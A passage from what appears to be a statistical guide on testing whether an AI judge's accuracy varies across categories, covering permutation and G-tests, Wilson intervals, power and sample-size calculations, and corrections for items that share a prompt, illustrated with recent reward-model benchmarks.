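A permutation test gets nearly the same answer by simulation. The tester keeps the 668 correct verdicts and 132 errors, shuffles them at random among the 800 items, and recalculates the statistic. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share with a statistic of at least 9.44. About 240 shuffles should reach that value, and the simulated p-value will usually be within 0.003 of the exact one. The method also works for other measures, such as the gap in accuracy between the best and worst categories.

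The tester needs to keep related observations together when shuffling. *DXSP*, a study of gestures in persuasive conversations, had three observations from each conversation, so it reassigned the outcomes of whole conversations in each of its 10,000 shuffles.

Another version of the overall test is the likelihood-ratio test, or G-test. It compares how probable the results are if each category has its own accuracy with how probable they are if all share one:

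G = 2 Σ observed × ln(observed / expected)

In the main example, G is 9.16 and the p-value is 0.027, so the choice between the two tests makes little difference. But the G-test relies on a similar approximation, so it has the same problem when errors are scarce. For the judge with five errors, its p-value is 0.028, further from the exact 0.058 than the chi-square test's 0.032. The Handbook of Biological Statistics shows the same pattern for nine injuries to the right knee and two to the left, with p-values of 0.065 for the exact test, 0.035 for chi-square and 0.028 for G.

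### Measuring the size of the difference

A p-value does not show how large the differences are, so the tester should also report each category's accuracy with a confidence interval. The simplest interval is the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it fails for very accurate judges. If a judge gets 20 out of 20 items right, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

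The Wilson interval avoids this. It includes every possible true accuracy that would put the observed figure within 1.96 standard errors, calculating the standard error from that true accuracy and not from the observed one. For an observed accuracy p on n items, with z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The intervals for the main example are:

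| Category | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 88% | 82.8% to 91.8% |
| Mathematics | 84% | 78.3% to 88.4% |
| Safety | 85% | 79.4% to 89.3% |
| Instruction following | 77% | 70.7% to 82.3% |

The intervals for safety and instruction following overlap, but this does not show that the judge is equally accurate on both. Two intervals can overlap even when a direct comparison would find a significant difference.

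The best and worst categories, at 88% and 77%, differ by 11 percentage points. This gap is easy to understand, but chance tends to inflate it. Even if the judge's true accuracy were 83.5% in every category, the gap would average more than five points. The usual 95% interval for the difference is about 4 to 18 points, but it assumes that the tester picked those two categories before seeing the results.

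Cramér's V summarizes the differences among all the categories. For a table with two rows, it is the square root of the chi-square statistic divided by the number of items:

V = √(χ²/n) = √(9.44/800) = 0.11

V is 0 when the observed accuracies are all equal. It reaches 1 only if the judge gets everything right in some categories and everything wrong in the others. *DXSP* uses the conventional labels, in which 0.10 is small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large.

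These labels are misleading for judges. A judge that scores 95% on 500 mathematics items and 65% on 500 safety items has a V of 0.375, a "medium" effect, but few developers would call a 30-point gap medium. V is also rarely 0, even when a judge is equally accurate in every category. With four categories, it then averages about 0.06 for 800 items and 0.18 for 80. It is mainly useful for comparing tests of similar size, and the accuracies themselves are more informative.

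### What the p-value does not say

The chance that the judge is uniformly accurate depends partly on how common uniform accuracy is among judges, so a p-value of 0.024 does not mean that this chance is 2.4%. Suppose a developer tests 100 judges, of which 80 are uniformly accurate. With a threshold of 0.05, the test will wrongly flag about four of these. If it detects 60% of the 20 uneven judges, it will correctly flag 12. A quarter of the 16 flagged judges would then be uniformly accurate, although each had a p-value below 0.05.

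A small p-value also does not mean a large difference, because the p-value depends on the number of items too. If the tester doubled the number of items and the accuracy in each category stayed the same, the statistic would double to 18.87 and the p-value would fall to 0.0003. With half as many items, the p-value would be 0.19. V would stay at 0.11 in both cases.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the answer that suited a particular user, and reported Wilson intervals that mostly extend about three points either side. InternLM2-7B was right on about 66% of 767 pairs on arts and entertainment, 72% of 989 on lifestyle and 75% of 1,074 on society and culture. A chi-square test gives a statistic of 17.7 on two degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.0001. Because the sample is larger, this is much stronger evidence of uneven accuracy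 than in the 800-item example, even though the gap (nine points) and V (0.08) are smaller.

Pearson noticed in 1900 that a theory could fit a small sample well and fail on a larger one. His first illustration used 26,306 throws of twelve dice. The chi-square statistic was 43.87, and he put the odds against such a result at 62,499 to 1. Yet the dice showed a five or a six 33.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for fair dice. The bias was almost certainly real but too small to matter in most games.

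Reporting only whether a result is significant loses still more information. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) used chi-square tests to compare how often language models accepted a counterargument when a user raised it in conversation with how often they accepted it when judging it neutrally. The paper lists each result as "Yes" or "No", depending on whether the statistic exceeds 3.841, the 0.05 threshold for one degree of freedom. GPT-4.1-mini has a "No" for a statistic of 3.58 (p = 0.058) and a "Yes" for 4.03 (p = 0.045), although the evidence is almost equally strong. Llama-3.3-70B also has a "Yes" for a statistic of 43.06, which is much stronger evidence.

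## How many items are needed to detect a difference

A test with too few items will often give a large p-value even when the judge is much worse in one category than in the others. The tester can avoid this by working out the number of items beforehand. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) describes how the number of items, the significance threshold, the size of the difference and the power are linked, so that any three determine the fourth.

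### The statistic when accuracies differ

If a judge's true accuracy differs between categories, the chi-square statistic tends to be larger than it would be if accuracy were equal. It then behaves like a sum of squared normal variables whose means are not all zero, and its distribution is called noncentral chi-square. The sum of the squared means is the noncentrality parameter, λ (lambda), which is zero when the accuracies are equal and grows with the differences between them and with the number of items.

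On average, the statistic equals its degrees of freedom plus λ. With four categories and a threshold of 0.05, λ must be about 10.9 for 80% power. The statistic then averages 13.9 with a standard deviation of about 7, and one sample in five falls below the 7.81 needed for significance.

To find the number of items that gives this λ, the tester needs a measure of how much the true accuracies differ. Cohen (1988), in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, uses an effect size called w:

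w² = Σ (P₁ − P₀)² / P₀

The sum runs over the same table of correct and wrong verdicts as the chi-square statistic. P₁ is the share of all items that would fall in a given cell under the assumed true accuracies, and P₀ is the share that would fall there if accuracy were uniform. For right and wrong verdicts, this simplifies to

w² = (variance of the true accuracies) / p(1 − p)

where p is the judge's overall accuracy and each category counts in proportion to its items. It is the same quantity as Cramér's V for a table with two rows, except that it uses true accuracies in place of observed ones. Since λ = w²n, the number of items needed is

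n = λ / w²

### Two worked cases

Suppose a judge's true accuracy is 85% in three of four equally sized categories and 75% in the fourth. Its overall accuracy is 82.5%, so three categories are 2.5 points above the average and one is 7.5 points below. The variance across categories is (3 × 0.025² + 0.075²)/4 = 0.001875. Dividing this by 0.825 × 0.175 gives w² = 0.0130, so detecting the difference takes 10.9/0.0130, or about 840 items (210 per category).

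If the fourth category's accuracy is 80%, w² falls to 0.00344 and the test needs about 3,170 items, or roughly 790 per category. Halving the gap divides the variance of the accuracies by four, so the test needs roughly four times as many items. The increase is slightly less than fourfold because the judge's overall accuracy is also a little higher. To see a gap half as wide equally clearly, the tester must halve the sampling error, which takes four times as many items because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items.

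| True accuracy in the fourth category | Gap | w | Items in all | Items per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 20 points | 0.217 | 233 | 58 |
| 75% | 10 points | 0.114 | 840 | 210 |
| 80% | 5 points | 0.059 | 3,170 | 790 |
| 82.5% | 2.5 points | 0.030 | 12,270 | 3,070 |

The 800-item test that gave a p-value of 0.024 was therefore about the right size to detect one category ten points below the rest (78% power), but it had only 25% power to detect a five-point gap.

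### Choosing the gap and the power

The calculation should use the smallest accuracy gap that would change what the developer does with the judge. Cohen's conventional labels for effect sizes, which he proposed for people who have no such figure in mind, are a poor substitute. For a medium effect (w = 0.30), his table gives 121 items with four categories, or about 30 in each. But if a judge is 85% accurate in three categories, the effect is medium only when its accuracy in the fourth falls to about 56%. Cohen warned against taking the labels too literally and advised researchers to write down the proportions they want to detect.

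Fixed numbers of items can mislead in the same way. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether a language model can replace human annotators, sets a minimum of 100 items. That minimum is reasonable there, because models that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100. But 100 items in all would give 14% power to detect a category ten points below three others, and 100 per category would give 46%.

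With a threshold of 0.05, the conventional 80% power makes a missed difference four times as likely as a false alarm, which is sensible if a false alarm is about four times as harmful. Cohen chose 80% partly because higher power would often require more data than researchers could collect. For a judge that will screen dangerous requests, missing a weak category could easily be the worse mistake. Raising the power to 90% takes 30% more items, about 1,090 instead of 840.

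Programs such as G*Power do these calculations. In a course handout, Newsom (2026) uses G*Power for a medium effect with one degree of freedom and gets 88 items. The formula gives 7.85/0.09 = 87.2, which also rounds up to 88.

### What else changes the number

A ten-point gap in accuracy is easier to detect when the judge is very accurate, because the variance p(1 − p) is then smaller. Detecting the gap takes about 400 items in total if the judge is 95% accurate in three categories and 85% accurate in the fourth, but about 1,420 if those accuracies are 60% and 50%.

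The accuracies of the other categories also matter. To detect a ten-point gap between the best and worst categories, 700 items are enough if two categories are at 85% and two at 75%, but 1,400 are needed if one is at 85%, one at 75% and two at 80%. A tester who wants to catch any ten-point gap should therefore plan for 1,400.

Errors in the reference labels make accuracy gaps look smaller. If 15% of the labels are wrong in every category and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to those errors, accuracies of 85% and 75% appear as 74.5% and 67.5%. The ten-point gap shrinks to seven, and detecting it takes about 2,350 items, nearly three times as many as with perfect labels. Paying for better labels may cost less than collecting the extra 1,500 items.

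All these numbers assume independent items. If several items share a prompt, the tester must multiply the total by the design effect.

### More categories

With more categories, chance produces larger values of the statistic, so the threshold for significance rises from 3.84 with two categories to 12.59 with seven. The λ needed for 80% power rises too. The table shows the effect when one category is at 75%, the rest are at 85% and all are the same size:

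| Categories | λ for 80% power | Items in all | Items per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8 | 500 | 250 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 650 | 220 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 840 | 210 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 1,050 | 210 |
| 6 | 12.8 | 1,280 | 210 |
| 7 | 13.6 | 1,530 | 220 |

The total grows faster than λ because one weak category contributes less to the overall variance when there are more strong ones. The number per category barely changes, so each additional category requires a little over 200 more items. A tester who instead divides the same 840 items among seven categories, 120 in each, has only a 50% chance of detecting the weak one.

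### Categories of different sizes

Test sets rarely have equal categories. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues have three times as many items for Focus as for precise instruction following. Suppose a judge's accuracy is 75% in one category and 85% in the other four, leaving out Ties. The power of the overall test then depends on which category is the weak one:

| Weak category | Items | 95% interval for its accuracy | Power of the overall test |
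|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | ±3.8 points | 99% |
| Factuality | 475 | ±3.9 points | 99% |
| Safety | 450 | ±4.0 points | 98% |
| Mathematics | 183 | ±6.3 points | 81% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | ±6.7 points | 76% |

If the same 1,763 items were divided equally, about 353 per category, the power would be 96% whichever category was weak. Most leading reward models score at least 40 points lower on precise instruction following than on Focus, and 160 items are more than enough to detect a gap that large. The small category is a problem when a developer wants to know whether a new judge has closed the gap, or which of two similar judges is more accurate on instruction following.

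Adding items to the large categories, such as Focus, would help very little. If a judge scores 80% on both Focus and precise instruction following, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±7.1 points. Unlimited Focus items would narrow it only to ±6.2 points, while adding 160 instruction-following items would narrow it to ±5.6.

### Equal or proportional allocation

A tester can sample categories equally or in proportion to how often each occurs in use. Suppose four categories make up 70%, 15%, 10% and 5% of a judge's work. A proportional sample of 840 items has only 42 from the rarest category. If the judge is 75% accurate on that category and 85% accurate on the others, the test detects the difference 28% of the time, compared with 80% if the 840 items are split equally.

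Proportional allocation is better for estimating the judge's overall accuracy in use. If true accuracy is near 85% in every category, it gives an interval of about ±2.4 points. A sample with equal numbers from each category, reweighted to the real mix, gives ±3.5 points because it has fewer items from the category that makes up most of the work. A tester who needs both overall accuracy and a comparison between categories can set a minimum for every category and distribute the remaining items in proportion to use.

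Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) chose equal allocation for this reason in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. They studied whether judges of AI agents' safety change their verdicts when someone rewords the safety policy without changing its meaning. They wanted to compare clear cases with ambiguous ones, on which a strict and a lenient human label differed. Only about 10% of the items in their main source, ASSEBench, were ambiguous, so a proportional sample of 300 would have contained about 30 ambiguous items. They took 150 clear items and 150 ambiguous ones instead.

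Weng and colleagues also stated their expected power in advance, which is still uncommon in research on judges. It was more than 85% for detecting a five-point rise in changed verdicts on this sample, and 80% for a seven-point rise on 200 items from another benchmark. Those figures would overstate the power to detect a difference in accuracy between categories, because each item in their study served as its own comparison, which removes much of the variation between items.

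### A study with too few questions

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often a judge's verdict changes when it compares the same two answers repeatedly. The study used 29 questions in ten categories, with two to four in each. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the two answers to every question 50 times, in random order. The flip rate is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one.

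The flip rates looked very uneven across categories. GPT-4o-mini averaged 39% on coding, 11% on reasoning and 0% on ethics, while GPT-4.1-mini averaged 22%, 32% and 27%. Both judges were below 5% on knowledge and roleplay. Yagubyan compared the categories with the Kruskal-Wallis test, a rank-based test of whether flip rates tend to be higher in some categories than in others. The p-values were 0.071 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.252 for GPT-4.1-mini, so neither result was significant.

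The 50 repeats could not make up for the shortage of questions, because they measure precisely how often a judge changes its verdict on one coding question but not how it would do on others. The sample size for comparing categories was therefore 29. According to Cohen's table for analysis of variance, a closely related test that compares averages, detecting even a large effect among seven groups takes 13 observations per group.

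Yagubyan acknowledges that the category tests had too little power, but still argues that task type matters because it accounts for about 31% of the variation in flip rates between questions. This is weak evidence because, if each question counts once, sorting 29 questions into ten groups at random would account for 32% (9/28) of the variation on average.

Concluding from the p-values that the judges are equally consistent everywhere would be just as wrong. Cohen describes a review of 54 articles from a 1984 volume of a psychology journal. Seven of the articles treated a nonsignificant result as confirming that there was no effect, and the median power of those seven to detect a medium effect was 25%.

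The study also measured consistency rather than accuracy, so a judge that picked the worse answer all 50 times would have a flip rate of zero. The two answers to each question were deliberately close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 in the judges' own scores, and the study had no reference labels for which was better. Even with hundreds of questions per category, the flip rates would not have shown in which categories the judges were most accurate.

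### About 1,000 items per category

Personalized RewardBench is at the other end of the range, with 767 to 1,074 pairs in each domain. Ma and colleagues report intervals of about ±3 points, but a true gap between two categories must be larger than that to be detected reliably, because the measured gap includes sampling error from both. For 80% power, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is almost six points with 1,000 items in each category and accuracy near 70%. The overall test across the benchmark's three domains is about equally sensitive.

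The most accurate judge that Ma and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72.4% on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. A chi-square test on these results gives a statistic of 3.39 and a p-value of 0.18. Gemini may really be a few points worse on arts, but even this benchmark has too few items to confirm a difference that small.

### When the sample is very large

Since λ = w²n, a large enough sample makes even a tiny difference statistically significant. If a judge is 85% accurate in three categories and 84% in a fourth, about 75,000 items give 80% power. With a million items, λ is 145 and the test is almost certain to reject uniform accuracy. Samples this large are feasible when a reward model is the judge and a program checks the answers, but few developers would change anything because of a one-point gap.

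In an example from *evalci*, a Python library for comparing test results (Chandrahas, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89.9% and GPT-4o 89.1% on a test of 14,042 questions. An ordinary significance test that treats the two scores as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.03. The 0.8-point gap lost significance only because Chandrahas corrected for the 36 possible comparisons among nine language models. A 1.5-point gap between two other models remained significant.

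A very large sample will also detect the false gaps that uneven label errors create. If a judge is 85% accurate in every category, label error rates of 2% in three categories and 3.5% in the fourth would produce a one-point gap in measured accuracy.

Adding items reduces only sampling error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found a similar limit in benchmarks that compare AI systems using one judge's scores from 0 to 5. A judge may consistently favor some systems more than other judges would, and adding items doesn't average this out. On one benchmark, two judges with 30 items each distinguished the systems as reliably as one judge with 77. A single judge couldn't reach a slightly higher reliability target with any number of items.

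### Power calculated after the test

Some researchers calculate "observed power" after a test by treating the observed accuracies as the true ones. This gives no information beyond the p-value. Cohen notes that squaring the w calculated from a sample and multiplying by the number of items gives the chi-square statistic. The calculation therefore sets λ equal to the observed statistic, so with a fixed number of categories, observed power depends only on the p-value.

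For the 800-item test, the statistic of 9.44 gives an observed power of 73%. With four categories, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives an observed power of 64%, and every nonsignificant result gives less. Reporting that "the difference was not significant, but power was only 42%" therefore just restates that the p-value was 0.19.

Observed power is also a misleading estimate of true power, because chance differences inflate the statistic, which on average exceeds λ by its degrees of freedom. If a judge were equally accurate in all four categories, the statistic would average 3. A statistic of 3 corresponds to an observed power of 27%, but the test would reject only 5% of the time.

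After a nonsignificant result, the tester can still calculate how likely the test was to detect a gap large enough to matter in practice, such as ten percentage points in one category. This probability depends on the number of items and the judge's overall accuracy, and hardly at all on the observed differences. Confidence intervals are even more useful because they show which gaps are consistent with the results.

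## When several items share a prompt

Test sets often contain several items built from one prompt, and a judge tends to get these right or wrong together. Two hundred such items therefore provide less information about the judge than 200 unrelated ones. A tester who uses the chi-square test, which assumes independent items, will often mistake sampling variation for a difference between categories.

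### How alike outcomes reduce the information

Suppose a prompt has one correct answer and four wrong ones, and the tester pairs the correct answer with each wrong one to make four items. A judge that undervalues the correct answer, perhaps because it is brief, can get all four wrong. A judge that misreads the question may also repeat its mistake across the items. If the answer labeled correct is wrong, all four reference labels are wrong.

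The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures how alike the outcomes within a prompt are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the judge always gets a prompt's items all right or all wrong. If the judge's accuracy is p and it has just got one item wrong, its chance of getting another item from the same prompt wrong is

(1 − p) + ρp

For a judge with 83.5% accuracy, this chance is 16.5% if ρ is 0 and about 42% if ρ is 0.3.

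Correlation makes the number of correct verdicts more variable. For m unrelated items, the variance is mp(1 − p). With correlated items, each of the m(m − 1) ordered combinations of two different items adds ρp(1 − p), so the variance becomes

mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would carry the same information.

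Suppose each category of the 800-item example has 50 prompts with four items each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 800 items carry as much information as about 421 independent ones. Dividing the chi-square statistic by 1.9 reduces it from 9.44 to 4.97 and raises the p-value from 0.024 to about 0.17, so the evidence that the judge's accuracy differs across categories is now weak.

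A much smaller correlation would also change the verdict, because the corrected statistic falls below 7.81, the threshold for significance, once ρ exceeds about 0.07. If ρ is 0.3 and the tester ignores it, a judge that is equally accurate in every category will fail the test about 25% of the time, five times the intended rate.

Sharing prompts also lowers the test's power. If the 800 items were independent, they would give 78% power to detect one category ten points below the others, but with ρ of 0.3 they give only about 48%. Reaching 80% power takes about 1,600 items at four per prompt, or 840 items from separate prompts. Adding items to existing prompts helps less and less. With 50 prompts per category, four items per prompt are equivalent to 105 independent items, ten are equivalent to 135, and the limit is 167 however many are added.

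### Estimating the correlation

The tester can estimate ρ from the number of errors on each prompt. This table shows one way the judge's 46 errors in instruction following could be distributed among the 50 prompts, beside the numbers expected if the items were unrelated:

| Errors on the prompt's four items | Prompts | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 15 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 9.4 |
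| 3 | 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.1 |

Too many prompts have no errors or four errors. To turn this into an estimate, the tester compares every two items that share a prompt and counts how often one is right and the other wrong. Four items allow six comparisons, so there are 300 in all. A prompt with one or three errors has three mismatches, and a prompt with two errors has four, which gives 74 mismatches, or 24.7%. Unrelated items would mismatch 2p(1 − p) of the time, or 35.4%. The estimate is

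ρ = 1 − 0.247 / 0.354 = 0.30

The usual estimator, which comes from analysis of variance, gives 0.31 for the same data.

The tester should estimate the similarity between items from the same prompt separately in each category and then combine the estimates. If all 800 items go into one calculation with a single overall accuracy, real differences between categories will make items from the same prompt look more alike than they are, and the correction will remove some of the difference the test is meant to detect.

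Estimates of ρ are imprecise, with an uncertainty of roughly ±0.15 for 50 prompts and about half that for 200. In the 800-item example, any ρ between 0.2 and 0.4 gives a nonsignificant result. If prompts have different numbers of items, m in the formula should be Σm²/Σm, which gives more weight to prompts with more items, because the plain average understates the design effect.

The effective sample size is an approximation, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) warns against using it in exact formulas for independent trials. Consider a judge with a 2% error rate and 50 prompts of four items. If the items were independent, the probability of no errors would be 1.8%. Using the effective sample size of 105 in the same formula gives 12%. A beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own error rate drawn from a beta distribution, gives 6.7% with the same ρ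 of 0.3. Kaur recommends intervals based on this kind of model when clustering matters.

### The Rao-Scott correction

Dividing the chi-square statistic by a design effect comes from survey research, where interviewers often question several people in one neighborhood. Rao and Scott (1984), in *On Chi-Squared Tests for Multiway Contingency Tables*, showed that with such data, if the null hypothesis is true, the statistic behaves like a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables rather than a plain sum. The weights depend on the design effects. Rao and Scott's simple correction divides the statistic by the average weight, which corrects its mean.

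For a comparison of k categories, where category i has nᵢ of the n items and a design effect of dᵢ, the average weight is

δ = Σ (1 − nᵢ/n)dᵢ / (k − 1)

If all categories are the same size, δ is the plain average of their design effects. The correction requires only the table of counts and the design effects, so a reader can apply it to published results without the individual verdicts. *On Simple Adjustments to Chi-Square Tests with Sample Survey Data* (Rao and Scott, 1987) added upper limits on the correction for more complicated models. For right-or-wrong outcomes, these limits also require only the design effects.

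Suppose the instruction-following items came from 20 prompts with ten items each, while the other three categories still had four items per prompt. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect for instruction following would be 3.7. The average design effect across the four categories would be 2.35, the corrected statistic would be 4.02 and the p-value would be 0.26.

When design effects vary, the weights are unequal, and the corrected statistic has the right mean but too much spread. *Rao-Scott Chi-Square Test*, from the manual for the statistics program SAS, describes a second-order correction that also adjusts the degrees of freedom. This correction leaves the p-value at 0.26 in this example, but it matters more if one category's design effect is many times the others'.

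In 1992, Rao and Scott published another method for clustered right-or-wrong data. The tester divides the number of items and the number of correct verdicts in each category by that category's own design effect, then runs the ordinary test on the results. Instruction following shrinks from 200 items to 54, and each of the other categories to 105. The statistic is 3.33 and the p-value is 0.34. This is weaker evidence than the averaged correction gives, because the category with the unusual accuracy also has the fewest prompts. The 1992 method accounts for this and is the better choice when design effects differ this much.

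### Clustered standard errors

Tests of language models long ignored the problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought in a remedy from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. If sᵢ is the score on item i (1 for right, 0 for wrong), s̄ is the average score and SE is the ordinary standard error, then

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items from the same cluster. If the items in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the items are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. The tester doesn't need to estimate ρ or have clusters of equal size.

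For the 50 instruction-following prompts, the ordinary standard error is 3.0 percentage points and the clustered one is 4.1. The 95% interval for the judge's accuracy of 77% therefore widens from about ±6 points to ±8. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors, 1.38, gives a design effect of 1.9, which can be used directly in the Rao-Scott correction.

Miller compared the two standard errors on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. The last two columns follow from the ratio:

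| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 2,890 |

RACE-H has just over a third as many questions as DROP but carries almost three times as much information about a model's average score. The implied correlations are roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. These models were answering questions, not judging answers, so the figures are only a guide to what the correlations might be for a judge. They suggest that 0.3 is plausible but that a tester shouldn't assume it without checking.

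### Too few clusters

Clustered standard errors need many clusters to work well. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested them and several other methods on small simulated test sets with known true accuracies, counting how often each method's intervals contained the true value. The CLT is the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a nearly normal distribution. On small clustered test sets, intervals from ordinary standard errors, clustered standard errors and a bootstrap that resampled individual questions all contained the true value less often than they should.

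Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. The model starts with a wide range of possible values for the overall accuracy and for how much the clusters differ, then gives more weight to the values that fit the results.

The simulation was a harsh test because its settings imply an average intraclass correlation of about 0.6, twice the value in the 800-item example, and true accuracies anywhere from 0 to 100%. It also favored the Bayesian model, which matched the process that generated the data. The problem with clustered standard errors would remain in a milder test, though. With five prompts in a category, the clustered standard error is based on only five prompt totals, and it is zero if the judge gets every item right.

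Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data, but there are partial remedies. One is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with a value from the t distribution, which is 2.78 for five prompts. Another, for the overall test, is to use the F distribution version in SAS, which can be more accurate than the chi-square version. These adjustments make little difference when each category has 50 prompts, and when it has only five, the best remedy is to collect more.

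### Bootstrap, permutation and estimating equations

Three other methods also treat the prompt as the unit of evidence.

A cluster bootstrap draws 50 prompts at random from a category's 50, allowing repeats, and includes all four items each time it draws a prompt. The tester repeats this thousands of times in every category and measures how much the accuracies vary. For the 11-point gap between factual questions and instruction following, the 95% interval would widen from about 4–18 points to about 1–21 points. The method works for any measure, including the gap between the best and worst categories, but it understates the variance by about 2% with 50 prompts and 20% with five. It gives intervals but no p-value unless the tester first shifts all the categories to the same accuracy.

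To get a p-value, the tester can run a permutation test, shuffling whole prompts among the categories so that each prompt's four outcomes stay together. In the 800-item example, the p-value should be close to the 0.17 from the Rao-Scott correction. The test remains valid with very few prompts, as long as prompts in different categories would be interchangeable if accuracy were uniform. They aren't interchangeable if one category has ten items per prompt and another has four, or if outcomes within a prompt are much more alike in one category than in another. The test can then reject uniform accuracy only because the clustering differs between categories.

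Generalized estimating equations (GEE) extend regression to correlated data. The tester models the chance of a correct verdict in each category, assumes a working correlation within prompts, and calculates standard errors that remain valid in large samples even if that assumption is wrong. With a design effect of 1.9 in every category, a GEE test of the example gives a statistic of about 4.9 and a p-value of 0.18. *Statistical Analysis of Correlated Data Using Generalized Estimating Equations*, an introduction for epidemiologists, shows with small worked examples that the method depends on weighting the observations. If ρ is 0.3, a prompt with 20 items counts about three times as much as a prompt with one item, instead of 20 times.

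GEE is the most flexible of the three because it can include other variables, such as answer length, but its usual test rejects too often when there are few prompts. *Extensions of Rao-Scott tests* (Lumley and Scott, 2012) offers an alternative by extending the Rao-Scott approach to regression models. The Rao-Scott correction is usually enough for a simple comparison of categories with plenty of prompts. Permutation is safer when there are few prompts and they are of equal size.

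### 1,220 legal comparisons from 100 questions

A judge's test set can be large but heavily clustered. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, started with 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They matched each question with six sets of legal passages, three with the passage needed to answer it and three without. Four language models answered each question with each of its six sets, producing 2,400 answers. Comparing answers to the same question and passages gave 3,600 pairs, and one answer was clearly better in 1,220 of them.

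Each question therefore contributes about 12 pairs on average, and many of these share an answer. If three models correctly answer a question and the fourth says the passages are insufficient, the fourth answer loses three comparisons. A reward model that overrates this refusal gets all three wrong.

If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.12 and the 1,220 pairs give about as much information as 575 independent pairs. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 4.36 and the effective sample size falls to about 280. Both effective sample sizes are slightly too high if some questions produced many more pairs than others.

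Franzone and colleagues kept all the pairs from each question together when they divided the data, so no question appears in both training and testing. Their confidence intervals, however, treat the pairs as independent, even though the 280 pairs used to test the reward models come from only 20 questions. Gemma 2-2B, a small language model, scored 61.8% before any special training, with a reported interval of 56.0% to 67.3%. If ρ is 0.3, the 280 pairs carry as much information as about 57 independent pairs, and the interval runs from roughly 49% to 74%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The paper's largest improvement, from 59.3% to 84.9% for another model, would still be more than three standard errors.

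A comparison between types of mistake would be even less certain. The full data set has 610 pairs in which the judge should prefer an attempted answer to an unnecessary refusal, but only 56 that depend on legal correctness and 38 that depend on completeness.

### Paraphrases and competing preferences

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark whose clusters have a more complicated structure. Each instance begins with one request and four answers in different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. For each answer, a language model wrote a prompt that the answer fits best, then two paraphrases of that prompt. Each instance therefore has 12 prompts, for a total of 13,164 across 1,097 instances. A reward model succeeds on a prompt if it ranks the matching answer first.

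Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the most accurate conventional reward model, succeeded on 56.1% of chat prompts, 53.4% of safety prompts, 45.2% of writing prompts and 42.0% of reasoning prompts. A chi-square test that treats the prompts as independent gives a statistic of 181. Dividing this by 12, the largest possible design effect for clusters of 12, would reduce it to 15.1 (p ≈ 0.002). The model's accuracy therefore differs across categories however strong the clustering is.

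The evidence for the smaller gap between chat and safety is weaker. The p-value is 0.02 if the prompts are independent, but 0.11 if the design effect is 2.

The true design effect is hard to guess because two influences push it in opposite directions. One is paraphrasing, which makes outcomes more alike. The Skywork model ranked the four answers identically for all three phrasings 58% of the time. Even if its outcomes differed whenever its rankings did, the correlation between paraphrases would be at least about 0.44, so three phrasings would give at most as much information as 1.6 independent prompts.

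Prompts that call for different answers, on the other hand, tend to lower ρ, because a preference that is right for one prompt is wrong for another. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always preferred the longest answer would be right on exactly three of the 12 prompts in every instance. Its accuracy would be 25% with no variation between instances, so ρ would be negative (−1/11) and the design effect would be zero. A standard error clustered by instance accounts for both effects, while clustering only the paraphrases would miss the negative correlation.

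### When each prompt appears in every category

So far, most prompts have belonged to a single category. If the categories are languages, the tester may instead translate one set of prompts into all of them, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues did. A difficult prompt then tends to lower the judge's accuracy in every language. This shared effect largely cancels out when the tester compares languages, so the plain chi-square test is too cautious.

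Suppose accuracy is uniform across k languages, and ρ is the correlation between a prompt's outcomes in different languages. The statistic then averages (k − 1)(1 − ρ) instead of k − 1. With four languages and ρ of 0.3, the average is 2.1 instead of 3, and false alarms occur about 1% of the time instead of 5%. The test will also miss more real differences.

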